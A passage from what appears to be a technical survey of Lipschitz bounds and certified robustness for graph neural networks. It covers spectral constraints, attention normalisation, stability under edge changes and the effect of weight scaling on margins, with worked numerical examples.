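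The third network also shows why the exact constant is hard to compute. A ReLU network is linear wherever the same hidden values stay positive, and its constant is the largest norm among these linear pieces. A two-layer GCN on Cora with 16 hidden features per node has 2,708 × 16 = 43,328 hidden values. Each can be positive or not, which gives up to 2 to the power of 43,328 pieces. Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for a shallow network, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time.

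When every layer uses the same symmetric Â, the graph does not loosen the product bound, because Â maps its strongest direction to itself. Row normalisation can loosen it. On the four-leaf star with self-loops, the row-normalised matrix P has norm 1.18, so ten layers contribute a factor of 5.1 to the bound. But P equals D^(−1/2) Â D^(1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of edge counts, so the inner factors of D cancel in a product of copies of P. Any number of averaging steps therefore enlarges a change by at most √(5/2) ≈ 1.58 in total.

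The choice of norm can make the bound far worse. *On the Importance of Sampling in Training GCNs* (2021) bounds a layer by the product of the Frobenius norms of its two matrices. On a ring of 2,700 nodes with self-loops, the Frobenius norm of Â is 30 and its spectral norm is 1, so this bound overestimates the graph's effect by a factor of 30 in every layer.

Recent theory still builds its constants layer by layer. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) derives a certificate whose constants do not depend on the number of nodes, using a distance between neighbourhoods instead of the Frobenius norm. For layers that take the maximum over the neighbours, each step of the recursion gains a factor of √d, where d is the number of features, because all the features can change by the full amount at once, each through a different neighbour.

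### A tight constant from the graph's eigenvalues

In *Training Graph Neural Networks Subject to a Tight Lipschitz Constraint*, Juvina, Neacșu and colleagues (2024) use spectral graph theory, which studies a graph through the eigenvalues of its matrices, to derive a tight Lipschitz constant for a wide range of GNNs. The constant takes little enough computation that it can be controlled during training. They keep the edges fixed and defend only against attacks on the features.

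For N nodes with C features each, the Kronecker product from the single-layer proof is an NC × NC matrix. For Cora with 16 features per node, it has almost 1.9 billion entries. Juvina and colleagues report that their method reduces the size of the matrices by a factor of N².

Diagonalising the propagation matrix gives a reduction of exactly this size. If A is symmetric, one can express the features in the basis of its eigenvectors without changing any Frobenius norm. In that basis the graph no longer mixes rows, and it only multiplies each row by an eigenvalue λ. A GraphConv layer without its activation, XW₁ + ÃXW₂, then multiplies the row for λ by the small matrix W₁ + λW₂. Its exact constant is therefore

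max ‖W₁ + λW₂‖ over the eigenvalues λ of Ã.

Each of these matrices has 16 × 16 = 256 entries. The norm is a convex function of λ, so checking the smallest and largest eigenvalues is enough to find its maximum. On the four-leaf star, with eigenvalues 2, 0 and −2, the weights diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 0.5) give a constant of 1, whereas the triangle inequality gave 2.

Adding ReLU complicates this because it acts on individual nodes, not on eigenvectors. The analysis remains easy when all the weights and all the entries of the propagation matrix are nonnegative. A positive input then keeps every ReLU on, so the network behaves like the linear network obtained by removing the activations. Turning some units off only removes nonnegative terms from the overall matrix, which cannot raise its norm. The ReLU network and the linear network therefore have the same Lipschitz constant, as in the first two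 rows of the table.

Neacșu uses nonnegative weights in this way to obtain tight constants for networks that recognise hand gestures from muscle signals. But the restriction limits what a layer can express. For example, the word "proof" cannot count as evidence against a paper being about biology. The thesis therefore introduces "ABBA" networks, which are almost nonnegative, and any network with signed weights can be converted to this form. On image datasets, ABBA networks were substantially more accurate and more robust than networks with only nonnegative weights.

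Juvina and colleagues train under the constraint with a projected subgradient method. Each step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, then replaces them with the nearest weights that satisfy the limit. The method updates one block of weights at a time because the set of pairs (W₁, W₂) that satisfy ‖W₁W₂‖ ≤ 1 is not convex. With W₁ fixed, the set of matrices W₂ that satisfy the condition is convex, so there is a unique nearest point. Juvina and colleagues compute this projection with an accelerated iterative algorithm within each training step. Clipping singular values, as Bechler-Speicher and Eliasof do, does not solve it, because the limit applies to a product of matrices.

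In return, the same guarantee allows a wider range of weights. If W₁ = diag(2, 0.1), the condition ‖W₁W₂‖ ≤ 1 allows W₂ = diag(0.5, 10), whereas the product bound would limit ‖W₂‖ to 0.5. Juvina and colleagues report that the constrained model is effective for node classification on several datasets.

### Limiting the frequency response of graph filters

A layer can also reach several steps along the graph at once. Arghal, Lei and Saeedi Bidokhti (2021), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Probabilistic Lipschitz Constraints*, build their networks from graph filters, which are polynomials in a symmetric propagation matrix S:

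h₁x + h₂Sx + h₃S²x + …

Here x holds one number per node, and training adjusts the K coefficients h₁, …, h_K. If x is an eigenvector of S with eigenvalue λ, the filter multiplies it by

H(λ) = h₁ + h₂λ + h₃λ² + …,

which is the filter's frequency response. The filter's Lipschitz constant is the largest |H(λ)| over the eigenvalues of S. On the four-leaf star, the filter x − 0.25S²x has H(λ) = 1 − 0.25λ², which is 0, 1 and 0 at the three eigenvalues. Its constant is 1, although adding the norms of the two terms would give 2.

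Arghal and colleagues state this result for every ℓₚ norm, but their proof works only for the Euclidean norm, because changing to the eigenvector basis does not always preserve the others. For example, the filter Sx on the star has a largest response of 2, but raising all four leaves by 1 raises the centre by 4, so its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is 4.

A layer has one filter for each pair of an input feature and an output feature. Arghal and colleagues require every filter to satisfy |H(λ)| ≤ c at every eigenvalue, and say that this bounds the network's constant by multiplying over the layers. However, a layer's constant can be much larger than c, because each output feature adds up several filters. In the worst case, all the filters respond with c at the same eigenvalue, and a layer with F input and G output features has a constant of c√(FG), which is 16c when F and G are both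 16. Keeping the layer's constant at 1 would require capping each filter at 1/√(FG). *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026) assumes a cap of 1 on each pair's filter, so the layer's constant can still reach √(FG).

Training again uses projection. The responses at all the eigenvalues form a vector Mh, where each row of M lists the powers 1, λ, λ², … of one eigenvalue. The projection should keep every entry of Mh between −c and c. Arghal and colleagues take the singular value decomposition M = UΣVᵀ and drop U, which reduces the projection to clipping each entry of Vᵀh at c divided by the corresponding singular value. Dropping U would be correct for a bound on the Euclidean norm, but U does not preserve the largest absolute entry.

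On the star, the procedure accepts a filter that violates the stated constraint and shrinks one that satisfies it. With two coefficients and c = 1, it limits h₁ to 0.58 and h₂ to 0.35. The filter with both coefficients at their limits passes, although its response at λ = 2 is 1.28. The filter that copies its input has a response of 1 everywhere, which the constraint allows, but the procedure shrinks it to 0.58. The response can be at most √K times c, so a cap of c/√K would restore the guarantee.

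#### Sampling eigenvalues when the graph changes

Some networks have to work on many graphs. For example, when drones communicate only with those nearby, the graph changes as they move. A guarantee for all these graphs requires the limit on H to hold at every eigenvalue that any of them can have. For adjacency matrices with n nodes, these eigenvalues lie between −n + 1 and n, an interval with infinitely many points, so the limit cannot be checked at each one separately.

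Arghal and colleagues use the scenario approach, which replaces the infinite set of constraints with a random sample. They draw m eigenvalues from some distribution and enforce the limit only at those. If

m ≥ (4/ε) · (K ln(12/ε) + ln(2/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for at least a share 1 − ε of the eigenvalues under that distribution. For filters with four coefficients, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 require 2,178 samples. The number grows only linearly with K, because the constraint concerns a polynomial in one variable, however large the graph is.

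This guarantee applies to individual eigenvalues, but a graph has many, and one violation is enough to push a filter's constant above c. If 5% of eigenvalues violated the limit, and a graph's 50 eigenvalues behaved like independent draws, 92% of graphs would contain at least one violation. An attacker who can influence the graph could also produce eigenvalues that do not follow the sampling distribution. The formula does not bound the size of a violation, although a low-degree polynomial cannot rise far between closely spaced samples.

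#### Source localisation and flocking

In the experiment on a fixed graph, information spreads from node to node, and the GNN has to identify where it started. Arghal and colleagues compared an unconstrained and a constrained network with networks trained on noisy or attacked inputs. At test time they either added Gaussian noise or searched for the most damaging change that altered no input value by more than a fixed amount.

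The unconstrained network's performance fell quickly as the noise grew. Training on noisy data slowed the decline, but that network also performed poorly once the test noise exceeded the training noise. The constrained network still performed well at high noise levels and lost very little performance on clean data. Under attack, it did as well as the network trained against that attack, even though it was trained without any attacks.

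In the second task, flocking, agents must move at a common velocity without colliding, using only information that reaches them through their neighbours. The GNN learned to imitate a controller that knows every agent's position and velocity. Arghal and colleagues sampled 1,000 eigenvalues uniformly between −0.75 and 1.25, the range in the training graphs. The constrained network beat the noise-trained one when the test noise differed from the training noise, and nearly matched the adversarially trained one under attack. The limit on the response also held between the sampled eigenvalues.

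The projection may explain part of this success. Its singular values grow with the number of sampled eigenvalues, so taking more samples makes the coefficients smaller. With 1,000 samples and four coefficients, the procedure as written keeps a filter's root-mean-square response over the samples below about 6% of c. The flocking results therefore support shrinking the filters strongly, but they do not show that the nominal limit c was right. Both tasks use continuous signals, for which small changes in Euclidean norm are a realistic threat. Neither experiment computes certified radii.

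### Why attention layers need separate treatment

The product bound requires a finite constant for every layer, and attention layers generally have none. A graph attention network (GAT) replaces the fixed weights of Â with weights that depend on the features. For each node, the layer computes a score for every neighbour, uses a softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes the weighted average of the neighbours' vectors. The score is a linear function of the two nodes' transformed vectors, followed by a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.

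Suppose a node averages two vectors, (0, t) and (0, −t), using softmax weights, and each vector's score is its first entry. The scores are equal, so the average is (0, 0). Raising the first entry of the first vector by 0.1 changes the weights to 0.525 and 0.475, which moves the second entry of the average to 0.05t. For t = 1,000, the output moves by about 50, which is 500 times the change in the input. Since t can be arbitrarily large, GAT's attention has no global Lipschitz constant, even though its scores are linear.

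Dot-product attention, the kind used in transformers, is even more sensitive. It scores a neighbour by taking the dot product of the two nodes' vectors, so a node's own features also affect how it weights its neighbours. If a node has the single feature x and its two neighbours have t and −t, the weighted average is t · tanh(xt). Its slope at x = 0 is t², so with neighbours at ±10, a small change in x near 0 changes the average by about 100 times as much.

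These constants are infinite only because the inputs are unbounded. *Size-Transferability of Graph Transformers with Convolutional Positional Encodings* (2026) obtains finite bounds by assuming that inputs have norm at most 1 and that the matrix transforming the averaged vectors has a bounded norm. A bound on the first layer's inputs also bounds the inputs to later layers, because a weighted average is never longer than the longest vector in it and each weight matrix multiplies a vector's length by at most the matrix's spectral norm. The resulting constant still depends on the scale of the features.

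#### Dividing the scores by the size of the inputs

Dasoulas, Scaman and Virmaux (2021), in *Lipschitz Normalization for Self-Attention Layers with Application to Graph Neural Networks*, remove the dependence on scale. They bound the derivative of attention by a sum of two terms. One measures how unevenly the softmax distributes its weights. The other is proportional to the length of the longest input vector times the sensitivity of the scores, and this is the term that grew with t in the example. Their method, LipschitzNorm, divides linear scores by both quantities that can make them large:

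score = QᵀX / (‖Q‖_F · maxᵢ ‖xᵢ‖),

where the columns of X are the input vectors xᵢ and Q holds the learned score weights. In the example with t = 1,000, the score of 0.1 becomes 0.0001, and the second entry of the output moves by 0.05 instead of 50.

For m output vectors and n input vectors, the constant is then at most e√(m/n) + √8, or about 5.5 when m = n. The dot products in transformers need a different divisor, the product of the two largest norms among those of the queries, keys and values. With this divisor, the bound is about 10.6 when m = n.

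Neither bound makes a layer contractive. Thirty layers, each with a constant of 5.5, have a product bound above 10²², which is too large to be useful. In GAT, Dasoulas and colleagues normalise each neighbourhood separately, so the bound applies to one node's output at a time. A change at a node with many neighbours affects all their outputs, and the total change can be much larger than the bound for one output. When all scores are equal, attention reduces to the row-normalised matrix P, which enlarged changes at the centre of the star in the earlier example.

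The normalisation also limits how selective attention can be. Because all scores lie between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another. A node with 10 neighbours can put at most 45% of its attention on one of them, and a node with 100 neighbours at most 7%.

Dasoulas and colleagues tested whether LipschitzNorm helps train deep networks. In an ordinary 20-layer GAT on Cora, the gradients of the attention weights reached the order of 10⁸ during training, but with LipschitzNorm they remained stable. The table gives test accuracy on Cora in per cent. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output.

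| Model | 15 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| GAT | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| GAT with residual connections | 76.1 | 63.5 |
| GAT with LipschitzNorm | 79.4 | 69.3 |
| GAT with both | 80.2 | 69.4 |

The best ordinary GAT, with two layers, reached 82.3%, and the best normalised one, with five, reached 83.1%. On the standard task, the method therefore mostly prevented the loss of accuracy caused by depth. It helped more when the researchers removed the features of all unlabelled nodes, so that information had to travel further. The best ordinary GAT then reached 65.3% on Cora, and the best normalised one, with 11 layers, reached 75.3%. Dasoulas and colleagues did not test attacks, so these gains are evidence about training, not robustness.

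### Hard constraints and soft penalties

Neacșu points out that penalising the network's derivatives limits its sensitivity only locally, whereas constraining the spectral norm of every layer gives a global bound but requires more computation. A network trained with a penalty can still have a valid certificate, because one can compute the product bound from its final weights. A hard constraint fixes the value of that bound before training begins.

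*Training Stable Graph Neural Networks Through Constrained Learning* (Cerviño, Ruiz and Ribeiro, 2021) imposes a stability condition on the GNN over a distribution of perturbed graphs. It uses a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight of the constraint during training. Arghal and colleagues object that this method does not guarantee that the final network satisfies the constraint. *Graph neural networks and non-commuting operators* (2024) constrains the filters of networks that combine several graphs on the same nodes, such as two similarity graphs for recommending films.

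*To Predict or to Reject* (2023) uses spectral normalisation instead of a penalty to keep the Lipschitz constant of every graph convolution at or below 1. The paper describes this method as strict, but it estimates the spectral norm by power iteration, which can leave the true norm slightly above 1. An excess of 1% per layer raises the product bound to 1.35 after 30 layers.

One can avoid both projection and estimation by writing the weights in a form that always satisfies the limit. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) does this for deep networks in general. In the simplest case of its formula, training adjusts an unrestricted matrix W, and the layer uses

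B = W(αI + WᵀW)^(−1/2)

for some α > 0. This turns each singular value s of W into s/√(α + s²), which is always below 1. With α = 1, diag(1.5, 0.3) becomes diag(0.83, 0.29). The general formula handles conditions of the form BᵀCB ≤ D, which can link the weights of different layers, so the limit can apply to the network from end to end. The cost is a matrix square root and an inverse at each evaluation.

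Deep GNNs can train well under hard limits on each layer's Lipschitz constant. *Taming Gradient Oversmoothing and Expansion in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) capped these constants by normalising the weights in GCNs and GATs with residual connections. With caps of 1 and 0.25, test accuracy stayed roughly constant up to 512 layers. A 64-layer GCN with the cap of 0.25 reached 100% training accuracy on all three graphs tested and converged fastest. But if a cap covers only the learned part of a layer, the residual connection adds 1 to the layer's constant. With a cap of 0.25, the product bound for 64 layers is then 1.25⁶⁴, about 1.6 million, which is too large to give a useful certificate.

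## What the proofs say when edges change

The bounds so far apply to two feature matrices on the same graph. A structure attack replaces the propagation matrix Â with another matrix Â′, so the network computes a different function of the same input. Contractiveness in the features does not limit the resulting change in output, because it only bounds how far apart the same function's outputs are for two inputs. For example, deleting the link between papers Q and R changed P's vector even though all the features stayed the same.

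Small weight norms still help, because they prevent an error from growing as it passes through later layers. But changed edges introduce new error at every layer, and small norms do not prevent that.

### How the error builds up

Let X_l be the node vectors after l layers on the original graph and X′_l those on the changed graph, with the same weights and the same input X. The error is e_l = ‖X′_l − X_l‖ in Frobenius norm, and e_0 = 0. The next layer multiplies by Â′ in one network and by Â in the other, and the difference splits into two parts:

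Â′X′_l − ÂX_l = Â′(X′_l − X_l) + (Â′ − Â)X_l

ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, so

e_(l+1) ≤ ‖W‖ · (‖Â′‖ e_l + ‖Â′ − Â‖ ‖X_l‖).

The term with e_l passes on the old error, and the other term adds new error. Suppose that every layer has ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and no biases. Symmetric normalisation makes ‖Â′‖ = 1, and the node vectors never grow, so ‖X_l‖ ≤ ‖X‖. Each layer then adds at most ‖Â′ − Â‖‖X‖, and after L layers

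e_L ≤ L · ‖Â′ − Â‖ · ‖X‖.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2020), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks under Edge Rewiring*, give a bound of this form with the product of the weight norms as an extra factor. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) restate it in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. Limiting the weight norms reduces the extra factor, so the bound falls from about 1,230 · ‖Â′ − Â‖‖X‖ for ten layers with weight norm 1.62 to 10 · ‖Â′ − Â‖‖X‖ for ten contractive layers.

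The guarantee for edge changes is weaker than the one for feature changes. A contractive network never enlarges a feature change, however deep it is, but its bound for edge changes grows with every layer. Biases cancel when only the features change, but when edges change they can increase the norm of X_l, which multiplies the edge change.

### One edge between two isolated nodes

An isolated node has only its self-loop, so Â leaves its features unchanged. If an attacker joins two such nodes, each has two edges, counting its self-loop, and the pair's four entries in Â all become 1/2. The change in Â has the rows (−1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). It turns (1, −1) into (−1, 1), and its spectral norm is 1. The new edge replaces both nodes' features with their average. If one node has the feature t and the other −t, both become zero before the activation.

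For a two-layer network, the bound is then 2‖X‖. This gives no information, because each output has norm at most ‖X‖, so any two outputs differ by at most 2‖X‖ however the edges change. The bound is useful only if L‖Â′ − Â‖ is below 2.

Changing an edge between well-connected nodes changes Â much less. If every node has ten edges, including its self-loop, joining two nodes without common neighbours changes Â by about 0.10. *ASEHybrid* (2026) shows more generally that changing K edges changes Â by at most C·K/d, where d is the smallest number of edges at any node, including the self-loop. The constant C depends on the ratio between the largest and smallest edge counts, so the bound is most useful when all nodes have similar numbers of edges. In Cora, one paper has 168 links. If the least connected paper has one, the ratio is about 85, counting self-loops.

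Counting edges can also overstate the change. Joining 50 separate pairs of isolated nodes changes Â by 1 in spectral norm, the same as joining one pair, because the pairs do not interact and the norm measures how concentrated the changes are. *On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* deleted 10% of Cora's edges in different ways and measured the spectral change in the raw adjacency matrix. Random deletion changed it by 4.2, and deletion in the densest parts of the graph changed it by 9.2. PR-BCD, an attack designed to degrade predictions, changed it by only 3.8, so a small spectral change does not mean that an attack is harmless.

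#### What the bound can certify

A node's score vector moves by at most e_L, so its prediction cannot change if its margin exceeds √2·e_L. Suppose that each of 2,708 papers has 20 words, that each row of X sums to 1, and that every paper has ten edges, including its self-loop. Each row then has norm 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, and X has norm 11.6. For one new edge and two contractive layers, e_L is about 2.4, so the margin must exceed 3.4. No node can reach this margin, because averaging over neighbours and multiplying by contractive weights cannot raise any row's norm above 0.22, which limits every margin to √2 · 0.22 ≈ 0.32.

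The bound fails because it counts the features of all 2,708 papers, although one edge affects Â only at its two endpoints and their neighbours. Those 20 papers have a combined feature norm of 1. Using this norm instead of ‖X‖ lowers the bound to about 0.20 and the required margin to 0.29. The certificate then covers a single edge, but only for nodes whose margins are close to the largest possible.

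### How an attacker can raise the gain of a raw adjacency matrix

With the raw adjacency matrix A, new edges can also cancel the effect of limiting the weights. On the four-leaf star, ‖A‖ = 2, so clipping W at 0.5 makes the layer contractive. If an attacker connects the centre to five nodes that were isolated, the star has nine leaves and ‖A‖ rises to 3. With the same weights, the layer can now enlarge a change by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Over ten such layers, the product bound rises from 1 to about 58. The new edges also invalidate any certificate for feature attacks computed on the original graph.

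The normalised matrix Â avoids this problem because its norm is 1 on every graph. With raw adjacency, one could clip the weights for the worst graph an attacker might create. If no node can have more than nine neighbours, ‖A‖ is at most 9 and clipping at 1/9 is safe, but this lowers the limit on the weights from 0.5 to 0.11.

*On the Informativeness of Structural Stability Bounds for GNNs* applies the recursion to the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up the neighbours' vectors without normalising them. The resulting bound replaces the norm of the propagation matrix with q, the largest number of neighbours plus 1. It is smaller than the largest difference possible between any two outputs only if

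‖A′ − A‖ < 2q/L.

On Cora, q is 169. After random deletion of 10% of the edges, the bound passes this test up to 79 layers. On MUTAG, a set of molecules whose atoms have at most three neighbours each, it fails from the seventh layer.

Passing this test does not make the bound useful, as the same paper acknowledges. For a two-layer GIN on Cora with weight norms of 1, the bound is about 1,430 times ‖X‖. It passes only because the bound that ignores the edges is about 57,000 times ‖X‖.

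The paper's bound never passes for attention networks, however few edges change. Its proof assumes that a new neighbour changes a node's attention as much as possible, even if that neighbour receives almost no attention. The paper proposes instead using the attention that the added and removed neighbours actually receive.

### Relative perturbations and integral Lipschitz filters

The graph filters from the previous section are polynomials in a propagation matrix S. Changing the edges leaves the polynomial the same but changes the eigenvectors of S and the eigenvalues at which the filter evaluates its frequency response H(λ). The effect of an edge change therefore depends on how steep H is, whereas the effect of a feature change depends on how large H is.

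A filter can be stable to feature changes but not to edge changes, or the reverse. The filter with H(λ) = 1 copies its input, so it passes on every feature change at full size but ignores the edges. For eigenvalues between −1 and 1, the filter with H(λ) = 0.1λ¹⁰ shrinks every feature change to at most a tenth, but its slope at λ = 1 is 1. Arghal and colleagues cap the size of H to limit the effect of feature changes, and note that their method can also cap its derivative to limit the effect of edge changes.

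Gama, Bruna and Ribeiro (2019), in *Stability Properties of Graph Neural Networks*, proved the main theorem of this kind. They match the nodes of the two graphs as closely as possible and describe the new propagation matrix as

Ŝ = S + ES + SE, with ‖E‖ ≤ ε.

They call this a relative perturbation, because it allows larger changes where the graph is more strongly connected. They then require the filter to be integral Lipschitz, which means that for some constant C and all λ₁ and λ₂,

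|H(λ₂) − H(λ₁)| ≤ C · |λ₂ − λ₁| / (|λ₁ + λ₂|/2).

This implies |λH′(λ)| ≤ C, where H′ is the derivative. The response can change quickly near λ = 0 but has to flatten out as λ grows. If |H| is also at most 1, the theorem states that

‖H(Ŝ) − H(S)‖ ≤ 2C(1 + δ√N)ε + O(ε²),

where N is the number of nodes and O(ε²) stands for terms that are negligible when ε is small. The number δ measures how far the eigenvectors of E differ from those of S and is never more than 8. For a network with L layers, F features in each hidden layer, and one input and one output feature, the bound is L·F^(L−1) times larger.

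These constants can be very large. With 2,708 nodes and δ = 8, the bound for a single filter is about 835·C·ε. Because |H| ≤ 1, the two filters differ by at most 2, so with C = 1 the bound is useful only for ε below about 0.0024. For a two-layer network with 16 hidden features, the bound is 32 times larger. If E is almost a multiple of the identity, so that all edge weights grow or shrink by nearly the same proportion, the factor with √N disappears and the single-filter bound is 2Cε.

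#### The cost at high frequencies

Multiplying all edge weights by 1.02 multiplies every eigenvalue by 1.02. Suppose one filter passes only eigenvalues between 0.9 and 1.1, and another passes only those between 9.9 and 10.1. The change moves an eigenvalue of 1 to 1.02, which the first filter still passes, but it moves 10 to 10.2, which the second blocks. A filter that separates large eigenvalues sharply is therefore unstable under small relative changes. An integral Lipschitz filter is stable because its response is almost the same for nearby large eigenvalues, which also means it cannot separate them.

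Gama and colleagues call large eigenvalues high frequencies. If S is the Laplacian (the diagonal matrix of edge counts minus A), large eigenvalues correspond to features that differ sharply between neighbours. A classifier may need such features, for example to spot an account that behaves unlike its friends.

Gama and colleagues argue that networks avoid this conflict because their nonlinearities mix frequencies. On two connected nodes, the feature vector (1, −1) is a Laplacian eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. ReLU turns it into (1, 0), which is half of (1, −1) plus half of (1, 1), and (1, 1) has eigenvalue 0. A stable filter in the next layer can detect this low-frequency part. But ReLU turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1), which has the same low-frequency part, so the filter can't tell from that part alone which node had the larger value. The theorem guarantees stability but does not measure how much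 high-frequency information survives.

The conflict is milder for a standard GCN because the largest eigenvalue of Â is always 1, however the edges change.

#### Why the theorem does not cover most attacks

Gama and colleagues study errors in estimating a graph and graphs that change over time, and say they do not consider crafted attacks. Their theorem is hard to apply to attacks, as the example of the two isolated nodes shows. With a raw adjacency matrix and fixed node labels, the entry of ES + SE for that pair is always zero, so no E can produce the new edge. With Â, a suitable E exists, but its norm is at least 0.5, which is too large to ignore the ε² terms.

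Their experiments also concern mild changes. They built a graph of 1,582 films, with edges weighted by how similarly people rated them, and trained networks to predict users' ratings of *Star Wars*. In one network, a penalty during training kept the filters close to integral Lipschitz. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on the original graph, where the average error was 0.83 rating points with it and 0.84 without.

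One test rescaled the existing edges without adding or removing any. Another re-estimated the graph from fewer ratings, and the penalised network's output changed about a tenth as much as the ordinary network's. In both tests, the actual changes were well below the bounds. The results support limiting the filters' slope when a graph comes from noisy estimates, but they give no evidence about an attacker who chooses the edges.

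### Average change instead of worst-case change

The bounds above hold for the worst possible features. Zhang and colleagues ask how much the output changes on average when the features come from a given distribution. Let G be the difference between a filter's matrix before and after the edge change, and let x be a random feature column with one number per node. The matrix K holds the average products K_ij = E[x_i x_j], which show how strongly the features of nodes i and j vary together. The expected squared change is then exactly

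E‖Gx‖² = ⟨K, GᵀG⟩,

where the right-hand side multiplies the matching entries of K and GᵀG and adds them up. For columns of length 1, the worst case is ‖G‖².

The worst-case change from adding an edge can be much larger than the average change. For two isolated nodes in a graph of 2,708, the worst-case squared change from joining them is 1. If x points in a uniformly random direction, the average is 1/2,708, because most of its length lies on other nodes. For any given features, the squared change from joining nodes u and v is (x_u − x_v)²/2, so it is zero for two papers with the same words and large for two very different papers.

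Changes to edges that share a node can reinforce each other. Suppose a filter uses the raw adjacency matrix, every feature has an average square of 1, and an attacker joins u to both v and w. The expected squared change in the filter's output is 4 + 2K_vw, where K_vw is the expected product of the features at v and w. This equals 6 if v and w always have the same feature and 2 if they always have opposite ones. An attacker therefore does more damage by concentrating new edges on one node and connecting it to nodes that resemble each other. If the attacker adds one edge and deletes the other, the expected squared change is instead 4 − 2K_vw. According to Zhang and colleagues, this helps explain why it works to remove edges within communities and add edges between them, as an older attack heuristic does.

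They similarly claim that, for the Laplacian, edge changes at a shared node reinforce each other when they are all additions or all deletions. They treat E[(x_u − x_v)²] as a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but squared distances need not obey it. For example, if u has feature 0 and its two potential neighbours have 1 and −1, adding both edges gives a squared change of 2, while adding one edge and deleting the other gives 6.

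#### Several layers

For a network with several layers, Zhang and colleagues prove only an upper bound. If the filters and weights have norm at most 1 and the activation is ReLU, their bound for d independent feature columns is

d · ((L − 1)‖G‖² tr(K) + ⟨K, GᵀG⟩),

where tr(K) is the expected squared length of a column. The bound is not correct as stated, because the proof replaces the square of a sum with the sum of the squares and drops the cross term. Take ten nodes that are all connected to each other, use A/9 as the filter, and delete five edges that share no nodes. If all nodes have the same feature and the column has length 1, two layers with weight 1 produce a squared change of 0.044, but the bound is 0.025.

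Multiplying the bound by L corrects it. The corrected bound is still never worse than the worst-case bound, but the distribution of the features affects only one of its L terms. The other L − 1 terms use the worst case, so knowing the distribution helps less as the network gets deeper.

#### Attacks based on the expected change

Zhang and colleagues turned the formula into an evasion attack called Prob-PGD. It searches for the edge changes that maximise ⟨K, GᵀG⟩ by first allowing fractional edges, then keeping the changes with the largest values. They compared it with random changes and with an attack that maximises the worst-case change. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten trained networks. MUTAG is a set of molecules to classify, and ENZYMES is a set of proteins. The attacks on Cora changed 1,000 edges.

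| Network and data | No attack | Random | Worst-case | Prob-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, MUTAG | 70.0 | 73.2 | 69.2 | 42.9 |
| GCN, ENZYMES | 56.3 | 49.6 | 52.6 | 44.3 |
| GCN, Cora | 80.1 | 78.3 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| GIN, Cora | 74.9 | 71.8 | 73.8 | 56.7 |

The worst-case attack did less damage than random changes in three of these four comparisons. It is designed for features that may not occur in the data, whereas Prob-PGD uses the features that do. On MUTAG and ENZYMES, Zhang and colleagues computed K from the node features. If these are the features of the graph under attack, ⟨K, GᵀG⟩ equals ‖GX‖², the actual change in the first filter's output, which involves no probability. The results therefore show the value of knowing the features at least as much as the value of average-case analysis.

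The size of the attacks on the molecules and proteins is uncertain. The main text gives the budget as 5% of the edges, but the appendix gives it as 5% of n², where n is the number of nodes. For a molecule with 18 atoms and 20 bonds, the first budget allows one change and the second allows 16.

An average over features also doesn't guarantee robustness against an attacker who has seen them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared change exceeds ten times its expected value for at most 10% of inputs, but an attacker can search for the edges that do the most damage for a particular input. A certificate still needs a worst-case bound, at least over the edges the attacker may change.

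A large change in the output does not always reduce accuracy much. On Cora, the worst-case attack moved the GIN's output about 17 times as far as random changes did, yet it reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 3.2 for random changes. Prob-PGD moved the GIN's output about 45 times as far as random changes did and reduced its accuracy by 18 points, but reduced the GCN's by only 2. This difference between the networks fits the recursion, because an attacker who concentrates edges on one node can raise the gain of the GIN's raw adjacency matrix but not that of Â. But the networks also had different trained weights, and Zhang and colleagues did not limit the spectral norms of either, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of normalisation or test contractive layers.

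## Whether smaller weights also shrink the classification margin

The certified radius of a prediction is m/(√2·L), where m is the classification margin and L is the Lipschitz constant, so reducing L enlarges the radius only if m shrinks by a smaller factor. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani object that smaller weights reduce the margin exactly as much as they reduce the effect of an attack. This is true if every weight shrinks by the same factor. Clipping singular values shrinks only some directions, so it can make a prediction either more or less robust.

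### Uniform scaling changes no prediction

Mafi and colleagues remove the ReLUs from a GCN with T layers, so the class scores are Â^T X W, where W is the product of all the weight matrices. An attack that adds ΔX to the features changes the scores by Â^T ΔX W. Multiplying W by a positive factor α multiplies both this change and every gap between two class scores by α, so an attack that closed a gap before still closes it. They conclude that a penalty on the spectral norm of W cannot improve robustness.

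The scaling argument also holds with ReLU if the network has no biases. For positive α, ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z), so the factor passes through every layer. Halving all the weights of a three-layer network divides all its scores by 8, whether the input is clean or attacked, and the highest score stays the highest. With biases, the argument still holds if the bias of layer l is multiplied by α^l. If the biases stay the same size while the weights shrink, they have more influence relative to the features, and predictions can change.

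Rescaling the weights can therefore make any GCN of this kind contractive without protecting any node. If a two-layer GCN has weight norms of 5 and 8, dividing each matrix by its norm gives a contractive network that makes the same predictions on every graph and feature matrix, so the same feature and structure attacks succeed against it. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) points out that dividing any neural network by its Lipschitz constant changes neither its accuracy nor its robustness. The certificate doesn't change either, because m and L shrink by the same factor, as *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) shows for image classifiers.

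A large margin alone does not show robustness either. Multiplying a one-layer network's weights by 10 makes every margin ten times larger but moves no input farther from the decision boundary. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) warns that training for larger score margins does not necessarily increase the distance to the boundary.

### Clipping moves the decision boundary

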